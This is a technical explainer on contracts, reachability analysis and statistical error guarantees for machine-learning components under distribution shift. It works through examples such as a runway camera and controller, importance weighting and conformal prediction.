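# Contracts, reachability analysis and model repair for machine-learning components

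## Contracts and the unwritten contract of a learned component

In software and systems engineering, a contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs and surroundings with a guarantee about its behaviour that holds whenever the assumption does. Contracts let engineers assemble large systems without re-examining the internals of every part. A learned component, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data (an image classifier, a perception network, a controller), usually comes with a test score instead of a contract, and that score carries over to use only if the data in use resemble the test data. Research on contracts for learned components aims to replace this unwritten condition with assumptions that engineers can state, check and reason with. Much of this research uses two groups of methods. Reachability analysis, in its most common form, computes the outputs or states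 a system can reach, and model repair changes a trained model until a stated property holds.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Programmers call the assumption a precondition and the guarantee a postcondition. Machine Learning Times' *Machine Learning Models are Missing Contracts* illustrates the pair with a small routine inside Python that approximates the square root of a large whole number $n$. The precondition is $2^{62} \le n < 2^{64}$. The postcondition is that the returned number $a$ satisfies $(a-1)^2 < n < (a+1)^2$, which puts it within 1 of the true root. The routine returns exactly $2^{31}$ for $n = 2^{62}$, but for $n = 100$ it returns 67,108,864 instead of 10. Because 100 lies outside the precondition, the contract allows any answer, and the wrong result is not a bug. A programmer can tell this from the two conditions without looking at the code.

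For components that run over time, the assumption $A$ and the guarantee $G$ are sets of traces, where a trace is the step-by-step record of one run. In *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a tool for verifying vehicles and drones with learned parts, a trace $\tau$ satisfies the contract $C = (A, G)$ exactly when $\tau \models (A \Rightarrow G)$. A trace on which the assumption fails therefore satisfies the contract automatically. *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning* (Mallozzi, Incer and colleagues, 2022) adds a condition for the component's surroundings, which satisfy the contract when every behaviour they can produce lies in $A$. A component can therefore satisfy the contract even when its surroundings violate it.

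This makes the classical contract all-or-nothing. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agents built from language models, objects that even a slight violation of the assumption voids the guarantee. It proposes contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to the violation, but acknowledges that there is still no way to infer and update such contracts for these agents.

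Two operations make contracts useful. The first is refinement, which settles when one part may replace another. Mallozzi and colleagues first enlarge each guarantee to $G \cup \overline{A}$, adding the traces on which the assumption fails. Then $C = (A, G)$ refines $C' = (A', G')$ when

$$A \supseteq A' \quad \text{and} \quad G \subseteq G'.$$

A part that works in more circumstances, or delivers more in the same ones, can take the old part's place. Composition yields the contract of two parts joined together:

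$$A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \overline{(G_1 \cap G_2)}, \qquad G = G_1 \cap G_2.$$

Both guarantees must hold, so the right side is their intersection. Both assumptions would also have to hold, except that one part's guarantee may already ensure some of what the other part assumes. The extra term on the left removes that portion from the combined assumption. Benveniste, Damm and colleagues (2018) cover the general theory at book length in *Contracts for System Design*.

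### A camera, a controller and a runway

Suppose a camera network estimates how far an aircraft is from the runway centre line, and a controller steers by the estimate. Let $y$ be the true offset in metres, $\hat{y}$ the estimate and $e = \hat{y} - y$ the error. Let $W$ stand for the stated conditions: daylight, a dry surface, a clean lens, the painted line in view. The two contracts are

- camera: if $W$ holds, then $|e| \le 0.5$;
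- controller: if $|e| \le 0.5$, then $|y| \le 2$.

A toy model shows where the controller's numbers could come from. At each step the controller moves the aircraft back by half the estimated offset, while a crosswind pushes it sideways by some $w$ of at most 0.75 m:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.5\,\hat{y}_t + w_t = 0.5\,y_t - 0.5\,e_t + w_t.$$

If $|y_t| \le 2$, then $|y_{t+1}| \le 1 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 2$, so an aircraft that starts within 2 m stays within 2 m. With an error of 0.6 m the same sum comes to 2.05, and the argument fails. (Take the wind limit and the starting offset as given from here on.)

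When the two contracts are composed, the joint guarantee contains both implications, which together give "if $W$ holds, then $|y| \le 2$". The joint assumption is $W$, plus traces on which the error is small but the aircraft is still more than 2 m off. A correct controller never produces those traces, so only $W$ remains to be checked in the world. The condition on the error no longer needs checking there, because the camera's guarantee discharges it.

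Refinement matters when the camera is replaced. A camera accurate to 0.3 m under the same conditions refines the old contract, and so does one that achieves 0.5 m at dusk as well as by day. A camera accurate to 0.3 m only under a cloudless sky does not refine it, because it does not cover all of $W$. With a camera accurate only to 0.6 m, the composition guarantees nothing about the offset, though the aircraft might well stay near the line.

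$W$ involves a circular dependency. The painted line is in view only if the aircraft has not strayed too far, so the camera's assumption depends on the controller's guarantee, which depends on the camera. This circularity is harmless as long as the argument runs forward in time: the line is in view at the start, so the first estimate is good, which keeps the next offset small and the line in view.

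Engineers can also work backward, deriving the contract of a missing part from the contract wanted for the whole system and the contracts of the parts already chosen. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) describes this operation, which is called the quotient. Given the 2 m requirement and this controller, the quotient is in effect a specification that the camera's error be at most 0.5 m whenever $W$ holds.

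In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) took a similar approach to an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The team separated the controller and the aircraft's dynamics from the camera and network. With perfect perception, a model checker (a program that searches all states of a finite model) found no way for the controller to fail. Proving anything comparable about the perception half was infeasible, because the network is too large and nobody can model the camera and the changing light precisely. The team instead computed the weakest assumption, which describes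 exactly those perception behaviours that keep the aircraft safe. This assumption tolerates considerable error. For example, when the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to one side and turned by more than 11.66 degrees, an estimate that places it near the line with the same heading is acceptable. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) points out that such an assumption takes no account of the network that will have to meet it. In that paper's case studies of vision-based landing, the contracts describe the actual perception component.

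A system sometimes needs no contract for its learned component. Vin and colleagues analyze an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar's error is guaranteed to stay within a bound if the car in front is wide enough, the laser's if there is no rain or snow, and the learned camera has no guarantee. The system takes the median of the three readings. When the radar and laser are both within the bound, two of the three readings lie in the same narrow interval around the true distance, so the median does too, whatever the camera outputs. A short proof covers this case, so testing can focus on rain, snow and narrow vehicles.

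Testing gives probabilities, which can also be combined. If the camera's contract holds on at least a fraction $p_1$ of runs and the controller's on at least $p_2$, both hold on at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$. With 0.99 and 0.999, that is 0.989. This lower bound would fall quickly in long chains of learned components. Such chains have also rarely been tried. *CUBICS* (2026) attaches such contracts to safety-relevant learned components and lets the guarantees of a perception module serve as evidence for the assumptions of the next component, but it evaluates only single components and leaves the chain to future work.

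### The contract nobody wrote down

Where would the camera's figure of 0.5 m come from? Almost always from a test on images that the engineers kept out of training. To see what such a test establishes, let the training distribution $p_0$ be the probability law that produces the pairs of input $x$ and correct output $y$ to which engineers fit the model, and let the deployment distribution $p^*$ (many authors call it the test distribution) be the law that produces the pairs it meets in use. Distribution shift is any difference between $p_0$ and $p^*$. The expected error of a model $f$ under a distribution $p$ is

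$$R_p(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big],$$

where the loss $\ell$ is, say, 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Held-out data from the same source estimate $R_{p_0}(f)$. Users care about $R_{p^*}(f)$. Reading the one as the other means accepting a contract with the assumption $p^* = p_0$ and the guarantee $R_{p^*}(f) \le \varepsilon$.

In Section 7 of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning, Amodei, Olah and colleagues propose "machine learning with contracts" as a way of looking at distribution shift. They argue that most learned systems come with an "extremely brittle implicit contract", which assures good performance only if the training and test distributions are identical. They add that this condition is rare in practice and difficult to check. Engineers have plenty of labelled data at training time but few or no labels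 afterwards, so a rise in the error rate can go unnoticed. In their example, a speech recognition system trained on clean recordings performs very poorly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions.

Deployment data can differ from the data used for certification even within a single benchmark. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of certificates for models that may decline to answer, used CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. Requests outside the assistant's topics make up 18.18% of the official test mixture but 6.25% of the pool used for evaluation. The study had to treat its own test set as a shifted deployment distribution, and its formal guarantees apply only to the distribution on which it certified the model.

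Many models do tolerably well when the data change. The complaint in the 2016 agenda is that good performance *necessarily* follows only when the distributions are identical, so anyone who deploys the model on a different distribution is relying on luck or on experience with similar models.

The agenda credits the contract view to three earlier works. *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014), a workshop paper from Google, lists the ways in which learned systems build up maintenance costs, including the erosion of boundaries between modules. A fuller version, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, explains that these boundaries erode because engineers use machine learning exactly when they cannot write the desired behaviour as program logic, so there is no specification for a boundary to enforce. The team calls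 the resulting rule of thumb CACE, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one example, a model learns to compensate for slight errors in a signal from another team's system. When that team fixes the errors, the model's input distribution shifts and its performance drops.

Bottou (2015), in the conference talk *Two big challenges in machine learning*, described the guarantees of trained models as "weak contracts". A sorting routine will sort any data, however strange, even when a clever programmer finds an unusual use for it. But a trained object recogniser advertised as detecting 1,000 categories with less than 1% errors may output nonsense if an unusual use feeds it pictures unlike the test set. The talk also describes two teams who share a web page. One team's code shows a few random recommendations to discover what users like. The other team's code learns which items get few clicks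 and shrinks their font. The random recommendations then do badly, so the first team concludes that exploration has little left to find and cuts it back. Both modules worked as intended, but each one's training data depended on the other's behaviour, and no interface recorded that dependence.

The third work is Liang's talk "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI", given at *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), a symposium on the societal impact of machine learning. Follow-up slides by Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2017), *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, lay out the argument. Classical learning theory assumes that the training and test distributions are equal, and its relaxations assume that they are close. Neither assumption covers large changes, such as those caused by disasters or adversaries. The slides propose different guarantees, for instance that a model either gives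 the correct answer or outputs "don't know".

These works use "weak" in different senses. Bottou's "weak" contract guarantees little, whereas the 2016 agenda calls for "weaker contracts" in the sense of contracts that assume less about the world. In the refinement order of the previous pages, a contract that assumes less for the same guarantee is the stronger one.

### Averages, and statements about every input

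The implicit contract guarantees only average performance, which can hide errors concentrated in one region. Suppose a classifier is wrong on every input in some region $B$ and right everywhere else. If the training distribution gives $B$ a probability of 1%, the average error is 1%. If the deployment distribution gives $B$ a probability of 50%, the same model's error rises to 50%. Such a shift can also occur because something selects the model's inputs. Liang and colleagues consider this case for a model that errs on 1% of instances. An adversary looks for the errors on purpose, and an agent that maximises a score may be drawn to them because they look good.

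The alternative is a statement about every input in a set. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA overview, writes it for a network $f$ with a bounded input domain $D$ and a correctness property $\varphi$ as

$$\forall x \in D:\quad y = f(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(x, y).$$

Once proved, this holds under every distribution that stays inside $D$, including one chosen by an adversary. In Vin and colleagues' definitions, the procedure for checking proofs receives the distribution of traces as an input but never uses it, and returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not. Their testing procedure instead draws $n$ runs from the distribution and computes a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds. A thousand runs without a failure give a bound of about 99.7% at 95% confidence, but only for that distribution, and for the simulator rather than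 the road.

To make the universal statement, someone must write down $D$ and $\varphi$, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Goodloe remarks that gigabytes of labelled bird photographs do not tell anyone what a specification of a hummingbird would be. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the few properties they can write. A popular one is local robustness, which requires a classifier $N$ to give every $x$ with $\|x - x_0\| \le \delta$ the same label as a particular input $x_0$. This is a modest property, because a network can satisfy it with the wrong label throughout, and a small ball of pixel changes leaves out most effects of weather on a picture, such as the fog that lowers a digit classifier's accuracy. Specifications are easier to write where engineers already know how to build the system by conventional means. Goodloe's example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises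 aircraft how to turn and climb. It has requirements that exist independently of any data set and that a program can check.

### Four assumptions a contract can rest on

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists sensor quality, environmental conditions, delay limits, distribution shift and the operating domain as possible assumptions, and warns that writing them down documents a component without guaranteeing anything about it. For the purpose of proof, assumptions fall into four kinds.

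| Assumption | In symbols | What it can support | Methods that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment data follow the training distribution | $p^* = p_0$ | A bound on average error | Held-out testing, classical learning theory, standard conformal prediction |
| The deployment distribution lies within a stated distance of the training distribution | $d(p^*, p_0) \le \rho$ | A bound on average error under the worst distribution in range | Distributionally robust training and its certificates |
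| Each input lies inside a stated set | $x \in D$ | A property of every output | Methods that bound a network's outputs, provable repair of networks |
| A model of the system is right up to a bounded error | $s_{t+1} = g(s_t, u_t) + d_t$, with $\lVert d_t \rVert \le \bar{d}$ | A property of every run | Reachable sets of controlled systems, fallback policies, proof and repair of controllers |

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, and distributionally robust training minimises the error under the worst distribution in the permitted range. In the last row, $s$ is the system's state, $u$ the control input and $d$ the disturbance. Repairing probabilistic models also belongs in that row, but a model made of transition probabilities replaces the equation.

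The assumptions differ most in how an engineer could detect their failure. If $D$ is a range of sensor values, a program can test each input as it arrives. A model error shows up as a gap between the predicted and the measured state. A claim about distributions can fail without any single input looking wrong, and someone has to choose the distance $\rho$ before seeing the deployment data.

Composition combines contracts from different rows. In the runway example, the controller's contract assumes a model with bounded wind and bounded estimation error. If the 0.5 m figure comes from held-out images, the camera's contract assumes $p^* = p_0$ and bounds the frequency of large errors without excluding them. The composed guarantee inherits both limitations, so even with a rigorous proof about the controller, the claim about the aircraft is statistical and no longer applies when the image distribution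 changes.

### Two meanings of "reachability analysis"

In most papers, "reachability analysis" means computing which states a system can reach. The analysis starts from a set of states, applies every permitted disturbance, and collects all the states that can result. For the toy runway model with initial offsets in $[-1, 1]$, the reachable set after one step is $[-1.5, 1.5]$, then $[-1.75, 1.75]$, then $[-1.875, 1.875]$, and so on, approaching 2 m on either side without crossing it. If the reachable set never contains a forbidden state, the system is safe. Păsăreanu and colleagues use the term this way when their tool checks whether an error state is reachable, and it has the same meaning for methods that compute all outputs a network can give for a set of inputs. The analysis has to cover the learned component itself, or at least a bound on its errors.

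The 2016 agenda uses "reachability analysis" in a different sense, to mean optimising performance on the condition that a known conservative policy can always bring the system to a safe region. The learned controller may take any action that keeps this recovery possible. On the toy runway, the conservative policy steers back by half the estimated offset, which is known to keep the aircraft within 2 m once it is there. If the learned controller moves the aircraft sideways by $u$, it must leave room for the wind, so it needs $|y + u| + 0.75 \le 2$. At an offset of 0.5 m (taking the true offset as known), it can choose any move from 1.75 m to the left to 0.75 m to the right. At 1.9 m, it has to steer back by at least 0.65 m. If it proposes a move that breaks the condition, the conservative policy takes over.

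This second use doesn't require analysing the learned controller, because the guarantee depends only on the model, the wind limit and the fallback. The agenda described it as a possible answer to what a system should do once it has detected unfamiliar inputs, and reported no known work combining it with methods for detecting them.

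## What statistical guarantees promise when the data change

The camera's 0.5 m figure in the runway example came from a test on images that engineers had kept out of training. Such a test supports a guarantee, and a short calculation gives its size. A second calculation shows how much error a change in the data can add.

### From a test score to a bound

Suppose a classifier makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 test cases, an observed error $\hat{R}$ of 2%. If the cases are independent draws from the training distribution $p_0$ and every loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true error exceeds the observed error by $t$ or more:

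$$\Pr\big[R_{p_0}(f) \ge \hat{R} + t\big] \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right side equal to a tolerable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R_{p_0}(f) \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the margin is 1.5 percentage points, so the true error is below about 3.5%. An exact binomial calculation would lower this bound to about 2.4%, because Hoeffding's inequality does not use the fact that rare mistakes vary little from sample to sample. The formula does not depend on the model's size or design, provided nobody used the test cases to choose the model. An engineer who tries 1,000 models on the same test set and keeps the best has to divide $\delta$ by 1,000, which raises the bound to about 4.4%.

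### How much a shift can add

The bound concerns $p_0$, and deployment cases come from $p^*$. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap between the two errors satisfies

$$R_{p^*}(f) - R_{p_0}(f) = \int \ell\,(p^* - p_0) \;\le\; \int_{p^* > p_0} (p^* - p_0) \;=\; \mathrm{TV}(p^*, p_0).$$

The inequality holds because the loss is at most 1 where $p^*$ is the larger of the two and at least 0 everywhere else. The quantity on the right is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. A distance of 0.1 can add up to ten percentage points of error, so the bound rises from 3.5% to 13.5%.

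A model's error can rise by the full total variation distance. In the previous section's example, where the share of inputs in the classifier's failure region $B$ rises from 1% to 50%, the total variation distance and the rise in error are both 0.49.

Since $p_0$ and $p^*$ are distributions over input-output pairs, the distance includes changes in both the inputs and the correct answers. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a bound with one term for the total variation distance between the input distributions and another for the average gap between the old and new labelling rules. Unlabelled deployment data give no information about the gap between the rules.

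Even for the inputs alone, nobody has a good way to measure the distance when the data are high-dimensional. For any single event, such as "the image is darker than average", the frequencies in a training sample and a deployment sample can be used to estimate the difference between the two probabilities, which is a lower limit on the distance. An upper limit requires checking every event. Two finite samples of photographs have no picture in common, so the event "the picture is in the deployment sample" has frequency 0 in the training sample and 1 in the deployment sample. The naive estimate of the distance is therefore 1, even if both samples come from the same distribution. Sorting the pictures into cells doesn't help, because ten brightness levels for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image make $10^{784}$ cells, nearly all of them empty.

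Distances that account for how similar two inputs are have the same problem. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. According to *Concave Certificates* (2026), a Wasserstein ball around a sample of $N$ points in $n$ dimensions needs a radius of order $N^{-1/n}$ to contain the distribution that produced the sample. Halving that radius takes $2^n$ times as many points, which is about a million times as many for $n = 20$.

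A known distance can also be too large to be useful. Suppose the 784 pixels are independent normal variables and each pixel's mean shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation. The total variation distance between the old and new image distributions is then 0.84, and the bound on the error rises to 87%.

### Reweighting the test cases

Covariate shift is a narrower assumption about what changes. The inputs follow a new distribution, but each input keeps its old probabilities for each output, so $p^*(y \mid x) = p_0(y \mid x)$. The deployment error is then a weighted average over the training distribution:

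$$R_{p^*}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x), y)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}.$$

In the example with region $B$, this method, called importance weighting, gives a test case inside $B$ a weight of 50 and a case outside a weight of about 0.5. About 100 of 10,000 test cases fall in $B$. The classifier gets all of these wrong, and each counts fifty times, so the weighted error is the correct 50%.

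The weighted estimate is noisier than an ordinary one because a few cases with large weights dominate it. As a rule of thumb, $n$ weighted cases are about as informative as $n / \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[w^2]$ ordinary ones, a number statisticians call the effective sample size. For region $B$, $\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[w^2]$ is about 25, so the 10,000 weighted cases are equivalent to about 400 ordinary ones.

A normal distribution shows how fast the value of the data can collapse. Let the training inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let deployment move the mean to $m$. Then $w(x) = e^{mx - m^2/2}$, and

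$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[w^2] = e^{-m^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{2mx}\big] = e^{-m^2} e^{2m^2} = e^{m^2}.$$

| Shift of the mean, in standard deviations | Total variation distance | Second moment of the weights | What 10,000 samples are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.3 | 7,788 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 2.7 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 54.6 | 183 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 8,103 | 1.2 |

At $m = 3$, half of the deployment inputs lie above 3, where only about 13 of the 10,000 training samples fall. An effective sample size computed from the observed weights will also be too high, because most of the second moment of the weights comes from inputs near $2m = 6$, and 10,000 samples will almost certainly include none of those. The small shift in 784 pixels is equivalent to a single shift with $m = 2.8$, which reduces the effective sample size of 10,000 images to about four.

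Reweighting also assumes covariate shift, meaning that $p^*(y \mid x)$ is the same in training and deployment. Unlabelled deployment data cannot test this assumption because they don't include $y$. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the danger with a pair of examples. For one value of the parameter in these examples, training inputs are uniform on $[0, 1]$, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The learner must choose a threshold, predicting 1 below it and 0 above. The best threshold on the training data is 0.7, which is wrong only on the last tenth of the interval. If all deployment inputs lie in that last tenth and the labelling rule is unchanged, this threshold misclassifies every one of them.

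If covariate shift holds, the deployment inputs all have label 1. The threshold of 0.7 then misclassifies every one of them, and reweighting removes these errors by moving the threshold to 1. If the labels in that region have changed to 0, the old threshold classifies every deployment input correctly, and reweighting causes all of them to be misclassified. A learner cannot tell which case holds, because the labelled training data and the unlabelled deployment data are the same in both.

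### What no learner can do

Ben-David and colleagues turned such pairs into theorems about every possible learner, including learners not yet invented. They considered three assumptions:

- covariate shift;
- a small distance between the input distributions, measured only on the regions where two classifiers from the learner's class disagree;
- the existence of some classifier in the class with low error on both training and deployment data.

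Covariate shift with only one of the other two assumptions is not enough. For any learner without deployment labels and any sample sizes, there is a labelling rule under which, with probability at least 1/2, the learner's error is at least 1/2, which is no better than random guessing.

The proof interleaves two sets of points. Training inputs sit at odd multiples of a tiny step, all with label 0, and deployment inputs sit at the even multiples. The two sets look alike to any simple classifier. Covariate shift assumes that the same input keeps the same label. Because the two sets share no point, this assumption holds whatever labels the even points have, and the training data give no information about those labels. Photographs don't repeat either, so the assumption constrains their labels very little.

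Even without covariate shift, deployment error stays close to training error if the two input distributions are close and a single classifier does well on both. Ben-David and colleagues restate an earlier bound that limits the gap to the sum of the distance between the distributions and the combined error of the best such classifier. The distance can be estimated from unlabelled samples because it compares the distributions only on a limited family of regions, not on every event. Estimating the classifier's combined error, however, requires deployment labels. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) also makes part of the assumption testable. Its algorithm checks that the moments of the unlabelled test inputs (averages of products of their coordinates) are close to those of the training distribution, and the error bound relies on that check. Because the check covers only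 inputs, the bound still requires an assumption about the labelling rule.

More data do not remove the obstacle. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of samples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a version in which this happens even though the restricted distance is zero and the learner's class contains a classifier that makes no errors on the deployment data.

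Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, accept that a bound without assumptions is impossible, but object to planning for the worst labelling rule. If labels were chosen to defeat a particular classifier, it would score 0% after a shift, and in practice classifiers score higher. A useful bound therefore needs an assumption about the labels that is weak enough to be believable but strong enough to give a bound.

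### Contracts that assume less

The 2016 agenda proposed partially specified models, which fix some features of the distribution and leave the rest open. Its example is the linear regression $y = \langle w^*, x\rangle + v$, where the noise $v$ averages zero at every input, $\mathbb{E}[v \mid x] = 0$. The noise may otherwise have any shape, and may be larger for some inputs than for others. Training data still determine $w^*$ if they vary in every direction, because the condition implies $\mathbb{E}[x\,(y - \langle w^*, x\rangle)] = 0$, an equation between averages. Under any new input distribution that preserves the condition, the squared error of a candidate $w$ splits into two parts:

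$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[(y - \langle w, x\rangle)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[v^2] + \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[\langle w^* - w, x\rangle^2\big].$$

Choosing $w = w^*$ makes the last term zero wherever the new inputs lie, so $w^*$ is guaranteed to remain the best predictor. This guarantee doesn't limit the error, since the noise may be larger for the new inputs. It also requires the relation to stay linear there. For example, a line fitted to $y = x^2$ for inputs spread evenly over $[0, 1]$ is off by at most 0.17 on that interval, but by 6.2 at $x = 3$.

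**Unsupervised risk estimation** gives up on keeping the error low and tries to measure it without labels. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, assume that the input splits into three views that are independent of one another once the correct label is known, and that the loss is a sum of one term per view (plus a term that needs no label). A simplified case shows why agreement between views reveals accuracy. Let three classifiers, one for each view, answer $+1$ or $-1$, and let classifier $i$ err with probability $e_i$ whichever label is correct. Then the average product of two answers is

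$$c_{ij} = (1 - 2e_i)(1 - 2e_j), \qquad \text{so} \qquad (1 - 2e_1)^2 = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

If classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 82% of unlabelled cases and each agrees with classifier 3 on 74%, the products are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48. The formula then gives $1 - 2e_1 = 0.8$, so classifier 1 has an error rate of 10%.

The square root could also be $-0.8$, which would mean an error rate of 90%. Unlabelled data cannot show whether the names of the two classes have been swapped, so Steinhardt and Liang estimate the error under the matching of names to classes that makes it lowest. For $k$ classes, their method solves similar equations for averages of products of two and three views. The number of unlabelled cases needed for accuracy $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ and polynomially in $k$, and does not depend on the dimension of the input. This number rises steeply when a class is rare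 or when two classes produce similar losses.

The training and deployment distributions may differ by any amount, as long as the deployment data have the three-view structure. Steinhardt and Liang present this as a contract in answer to Bottou's talk. They tested it on handwritten digits, assembling each image from three pictures of the same digit so that the assumption held by construction. As they increased the dimming towards the edges of the test images, the estimate from 10,000 unlabelled images stayed close to the true risk. Ordinary data rarely have such views. If three classifiers make the same mistakes, they always agree, and the formula above would put their error at zero.

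**Disagreement bounds** assume that the true labelling rule is not much stranger than a simple classifier. To apply the method of Rosenfeld and Garg, an engineer takes the deployed classifier $\hat{h}$ and trains a critic $h'$, a linear classifier on the network's own features or outputs. The critic should agree with $\hat{h}$ on training data and disagree with it as often as possible on unlabelled deployment data. The assumption is that the true labels do not produce a larger rise in disagreement than the critic does. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

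$$R_{p^*}(\hat{h}) \le \hat{R}_{p_0}(\hat{h}) + \hat{\Delta}(\hat{h}, h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_0 + 4n_*)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_0\,n_*}},$$

where $\hat{\Delta}$ is the disagreement on $n_*$ deployment cases minus the disagreement on $n_0$ training-distribution cases held out for the purpose. With 10,000 of each and $\delta = 0.01$ the last term is 3.4 points.

On 11 vision datasets, the bound held in 98.9% of cases, while the best of four other estimators put the error at or above its true value in only 30%. This reliability came with lower accuracy, as the bound missed the true error by 15.0 points on average, against 6.7 for that estimator. The bound held in only 75% of cases for networks trained to produce similar features for training and deployment data. Such training removes the differences the critic relies on, and Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from their assumption.

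In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), Marchant, Cullen and colleagues found that with more than two classes, a critic can minimise its training loss perfectly and still fail to maximise disagreement, which makes the bound too low. Critics trained with their replacement loss reached the largest disagreement in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. With either loss, however, the bound still fails more often than $\delta$ allows when $\delta$ is small.

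**Distributionally robust certificates** name a radius in advance and cover every distribution inside it. If the loss changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between inputs with the same label, then

$$\sup_{q:\,W(q,\,p_0) \le \rho} R_q(f) \;\le\; R_{p_0}(f) + L\rho,$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and the labels move with their inputs. Moving probability by an average distance $\rho$ cannot change the average loss by more than $L\rho$. With $L = 2$ and $\rho = 0.05$ the shift costs at most ten points. A slight brightening of every picture has a small Wasserstein distance even when its total variation distance is close to 1, so this certificate can be useful where the earlier bound is not.

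*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) obtains a sound value of $L$ from methods that bound a network's behaviour over whole sets of inputs. Overestimating $L$ increases the certificate's allowance for the shift by the same factor. The certificate also needs a smooth loss, because the count of mistakes jumps at the boundary between classes. Past data can suggest a value for $\rho$, but cannot show that next year's data will stay within it.

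### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction builds its sets of answers without changing the model. The usual version needs $n$ labelled calibration cases not used in training. The engineer computes a score for each case, such as the size of the model's error, and sets $q$ to the $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$-th smallest score. For a new input, the output is every answer whose score would be at most $q$. With 999 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.01$, the runway camera would use the 990th smallest error. If that error is 0.5 m, the camera reports its estimate plus or minus 0.5 m.

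The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so its error is among the 990 smallest with probability at least 99%. Under this assumption, the guarantee holds for any model and any shape of distribution, though a poor model produces wide sets.

Coverage of 99% is an average over all inputs and all calibration samples that the engineer might have drawn. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, notes that with continuous scores and a large sample, about half of all calibration samples produce prediction sets whose coverage is below the target $1 - \alpha$. Aiming for $1 - \alpha + \gamma$ reduces the chance of a shortfall to at most $e^{-2n\gamma^2}$, where $n$ is the size of the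 calibration sample. Exchangeability can fail even without a dramatic change in the data. For example, images from one foggy landing resemble each other more than they resemble a calibration set collected over a year.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of a shift on 1,503 records of noise from aircraft wing sections. With a target of 90%, average coverage over 5,000 random splits was 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% when they resampled the test data to favour certain inputs. They corrected for the shift by weighting each calibration score in proportion to $w(x)$ and taking the quantile of the weighted scores. This raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from unlabelled data. The method requires that the shift be a covariate shift and that the estimate of $w$ be good. Its coverage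 also varies more from split to split, by about as much as the smaller effective sample size predicts. If the new input carries more than a share $\alpha$ of the total weight, the prediction set contains every possible answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the same idea works for label shift, in which the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not.

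The sharpest recent results concern the price of these weights. Pournaderi proves that for any rule that sets one threshold on the scores, there is some distribution on which coverage misses its target by an amount of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[w^2]\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}.$$

The problem that the second moment caused in the Gaussian example therefore comes from the shift itself, and no better threshold can avoid it. Earlier guarantees depended instead on the largest weight, which can be much larger. In one example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data and about 1% of the deployment data, so its members have weight 21. If the guarantee depends on the largest weight, 10,000 calibration cases count as about 480. The new bound depends on the average weight among the 5% of deployment cases with the largest weights. That average is 5.2, so the same data count as about 1,900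 cases.

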